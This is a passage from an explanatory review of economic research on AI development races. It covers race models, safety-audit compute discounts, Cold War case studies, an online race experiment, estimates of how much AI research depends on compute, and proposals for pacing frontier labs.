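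Competition can also slow firms down when they learn from each other's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that choose when to release an AI system. An early release wins customers but also reveals whether the technology is safe. If the two systems share the same flaws and private testing is unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to go first. But the model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, so it gives little reassurance about a disaster that nobody survives.

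These comparisons measure only the risk of accidents. A dominant developer could abuse its power without causing an accident, so the comparisons don't show whether a monopoly would be desirable.

### Discounts tied to safety audits

Cheaper compute is a poorly targeted way to improve safety because developers can use it just as easily for performance. In the example above, a 90% discount for one developer lowered the risk by less than one percentage point. A discount that depends on how carefully a developer behaves would at least reward safety directly.

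In Gan's model, safety requirements can help even when labs try to offset them. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs would put all the rest into making AI more capable, but the chance of disaster would still fall from 75% to about 54%. If the labs also agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly, the chance would fall to about 4%. The figures depend on the scenario, but the gap between 54% and 4% suggests that auditing only safety work would leave much of the danger.

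Jensen and colleagues leave the design of such contracts to future work. But Jensen writes in a summary that changing prices doesn't look like a very promising way to make AI safer, and that offering discounts to developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

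## Evidence from past races, an experiment and AI research data

The proofs and simulations show what happens if competitors weigh safety against winning as the models assume, but there is little evidence on whether real competitors do. Emery-Xu and his coauthors offer some historical cases, and two other researchers have since run an experiment. The best data measure only how much AI research depends on compute.

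### Four Cold War cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their 2023 model with four cases. They sort the cases by the gap between the laggard and a capable leader, and by whether the rivals' capabilities were private or public. The table gives their judgement of how much risk the laggard took in each case.

| Information | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low | Race for intercontinental missiles: high |
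| Public | Space race: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

The missile race is their main example of the danger of secrecy. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4.

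So the United States only believed it was behind. In the model, a state with private information still knows how likely each level of rival capability is, whereas the Air Force's estimate was badly wrong. The timing also fits the model poorly, because most of the build-up came after the Americans had discovered their mistake. By 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles.

The space race fits better. President Eisenhower did not treat an American satellite as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried, and one launch failed in December before another succeeded in January. But Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that this race was probably less dangerous than many others.

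South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, finished its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its secrecy seems to have kept rivals from responding. But the case does not clearly fit the description of a small gap, since South Africa was far behind the superpowers and, according to the article, its other rivals did not know how far behind they were. In discussing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the article attributes the restraint of countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could have built a bomb, to a gap that everyone could see. The treaty also offers its members civilian technology, and a country that starts building a bomb risks retaliation, so the gap may not have been the main reason.

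Emery-Xu and colleagues also interpret the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, as a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much difference extra effort would make. Physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. The project's cost reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. The project went ahead with the first test, Trinity, in 1945, although calculations had not entirely removed the worry, raised by the physicist Edward Teller, that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

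This sequence fits the prediction that risk rises with decisiveness, but other things changed at the same time. The United States entered the war in December 1941, which raised the stakes. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, so fear of a German bomb can't explain the risk taken there.

Cases that researchers pick to illustrate a model can show that its mechanisms are plausible, but not how often they operate. These four also show little about safety, because most of the evidence concerns speed, spending and secrecy, and none of the races ended in a disaster that harmed every competitor.

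### An experiment with paired races

An experiment can hold the rules of the race fixed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2.

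Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a participant's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

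The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time. One figure caption reverses this result, but the summary statistics are clear. The groups are hard to compare because South Africans made up 69% of this one and only 23% and 43% of the other two. The difference is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these null results. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. But in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

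The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice, but this was significant only when the regression also included first-round choices. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those ahead more likely to make another. The researchers caution that these associations may not be causal.

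### What the model predicts for laggards

The 2023 model doesn't simply predict that a competitor becomes more reckless the further it falls behind. With public information, its payoffs imply that a laggard chooses

safety = (1 − η) × leader's safety + 1 / (m × leader's chance of winning),

up to a maximum of 1. As the gap widens, the leader becomes more careful, which raises the first term. A laggard without much enmity has less reason to overtake a careful leader. But the leader also becomes more likely to win, which lowers the second term. The laggard pays for its own recklessness only if it wins, and that is now unlikely.

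Enmity (η) and decisiveness (m) determine which effect is stronger. When η is 0.9 and m is 5, a state hopelessly behind its rival chooses a lower safety level (about 0.3) than a state even with its rival (0.44). When η is 0.3 and m is 10, the state that is behind chooses the higher level, 0.8 compared with 0.67.

Between bitter rivals, the model's predictions can match the experiment's tentative finding that laggards take more risk. A lopsided race is still safer overall because the careful leader nearly always wins. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor match for the model because the countries that held back stayed out of the race, an option the model doesn't include.

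A setback in the experiment hurts only the player who took the risk, while a disaster in the model harms everyone. This difference affects the incentives except at full enmity, where losing is as bad as a disaster. People may also be more careful when their mistakes could hurt others, but the experiment cannot test this.

The experiment also does not test the model's central claims about information. The players started level and could see each other's choices and progress throughout. Those who fell behind did so because they played safe more often than their rivals, not because they had less capability.

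### How much AI research depends on compute

Data on AI research can show how much compute contributes to progress, which matters for any policy that works through the price of compute, but they cannot show how rivals behave in a race. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimate compute's contribution for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Research Professional News (2024) covered the later version in the journal *Research Policy*. The preprint uses 136 observations from two computer vision tasks: 96 models that classify images and 40 that detect objects within them.

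They measure progress by the odds that a model is right. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, and one with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1. Progress is the logarithm of the improvement in these odds over a standard model of the time. This keeps gains from looking small just because accuracy is close to 100%.

Researchers' skill is harder to measure. The team trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers. It compressed the authors' publication records, citations, funding and institutions into a single score, then used that score to predict how many citations each paper would receive and how prestigious its journal or conference would be. On papers not used in training, the score explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations. But citations reflect reputation as well as skill, and the score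 has no natural unit.

The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fit to the data is

growth of ideas = B × A^(φ − 1) × S^γ × C^β.

A is the stock of existing ideas, S is the researchers' skill, C is compute and B is a constant. φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. The exponents β and γ are elasticities, so a β of 0.145 would mean that 1% more compute is associated with about 0.145% faster progress. The team compares models from the same year to separate the effects of the inputs from general advances in the field.

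Pooling both tasks gives estimates of 0.145 to 0.176 for β (compute) and 0.278 to 0.298 for γ (skill). Doubling compute would therefore speed up progress by 11% to 13%, and doubling skill by 21% to 23%.

In a competitive market, a developer that spends its research budget efficiently would devote a share β/(β + γ) of it to compute. This capital share is 34% to 37% in the pooled estimates and 29% to 44% across all the main regressions. By comparison, American universities spend 3% to 20% of their research budgets on equipment, depending on the field of science or engineering.

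So compute matters much more here than equipment does in most research, but people still account for more than half of efficient spending. The compute-pricing model leaves researchers out, which is a large simplification. The estimates also cover only performance, while the effect of compute prices on risk depends on how much compute improves safety and how much harder safety becomes as AI advances.

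### From compute to economic growth

Besiroglu and colleagues go on to ask what would happen if all research came to depend on compute as heavily as computer vision does. Their argument is that an economy can accumulate compute faster than it can add researchers. If population grows at rate n and ideas at a steady rate g, the formula above requires

β × (growth of capital) + γ × n = (1 − φ) × g.

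In the long run, capital grows as fast as total output, which is g + n. Substituting this gives

g = n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − φ).

β appears in the denominator because of a feedback loop: better ideas raise output, some of the extra output pays for more compute, and the compute helps produce more ideas.

For their forecast, the team doesn't insert the estimated elasticities directly. Drawing on earlier studies, they set φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.4, and the value of β then follows from the capital share. A share of 34.3% implies a β of 0.209, and a share of 37.1% implies 0.236. The preprint doesn't state population growth, but 1% a year reproduces its results:

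- Lower share: 1% × (0.209 + 0.4) / (1 − 0.209 − 0.5) = 2.1% a year.
- Higher share: 1% × (0.236 + 0.4) / (1 − 0.236 − 0.5) = 2.4% a year.

American productivity grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1948 to 2021, so growth would be 1.7 to 2 times as fast. The same formula shows that this result is sensitive to the parameters.

| Parameters | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| The team's choices | 2.1% to 2.4% |
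| The same, but with φ at 0.3 | 1.2% to 1.4% |
| The same, but with φ at 0.7 | 7% to 10% |
| The pooled estimates of β and γ, with φ at 0.5 | 1.2% to 1.5% |

Estimates of φ in the studies that Besiroglu and colleagues survey range from 0.02 to 1.44, and at the upper end the formula has no steady solution. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. The forecast also describes a distant steady state, which the economy will take longer to approach if research fields adopt AI slowly.

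The data cover only models from 2012 to 2021, whose developers had plenty of labelled images to train on. Compute may help less where training data are scarce. The compute estimates count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. They also exclude papers that reported too little about their compute, which may bias the results towards teams that used it well.

### Bottlenecks and AI that does research

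AI can speed up some fields more than others. According to Jones in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If half of a project's work must still be done at its old speed after AI has done its part, the project can finish at most twice as fast, even if AI does the other half instantly.

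Besiroglu and colleagues assume a weaker kind of bottleneck, in which compute can substitute for people fairly easily. They test this assumption and find that it fits their data. Unlike a vision experiment, which runs entirely on computers, a clinical trial has to wait for patients to respond, so the same capital share may not carry over to medicine.

Economists also disagree about whether AI's value will come mainly through research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.55% in total over ten years, with the possibility, considered by Chad Jones, that AI could replace people in innovation and so accelerate growth. The forecast from the vision data is far closer to the second view, with AI adding about one percentage point to annual productivity growth once the economy has adjusted.

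Recent evidence from AI companies supports a large effect on at least one field, AI research itself. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, drew on internal information. According to AP (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

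According to the pooled vision estimates, a lab with the same people and the same stock of ideas would need roughly 50 to 120 times as much compute to double its rate of progress. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that the old formula doesn't account for AI systems doing research, in which case compute does some of the work that the formula assigns to people. Besiroglu and colleagues foresaw this possibility and noted that if AI took over research entirely, growth could accelerate without limit.

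Better algorithms also let a lab do more with the same compute, so labs could limit what their models achieve instead of the compute that goes into them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as writing code. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

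Developers need compute to test new algorithms as well as to train the final model, so a lab could make rapid progress through better algorithms, without larger training runs, and still depend heavily on compute. In that case, a cap on the size of training runs would leave much of the race unaffected, but a change in the price of all compute would still affect it.

To judge how much, outsiders would need to know how labs divide their compute between experiments, training and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public reporting on how labs allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI, and includes a first snapshot of the company's own figures.
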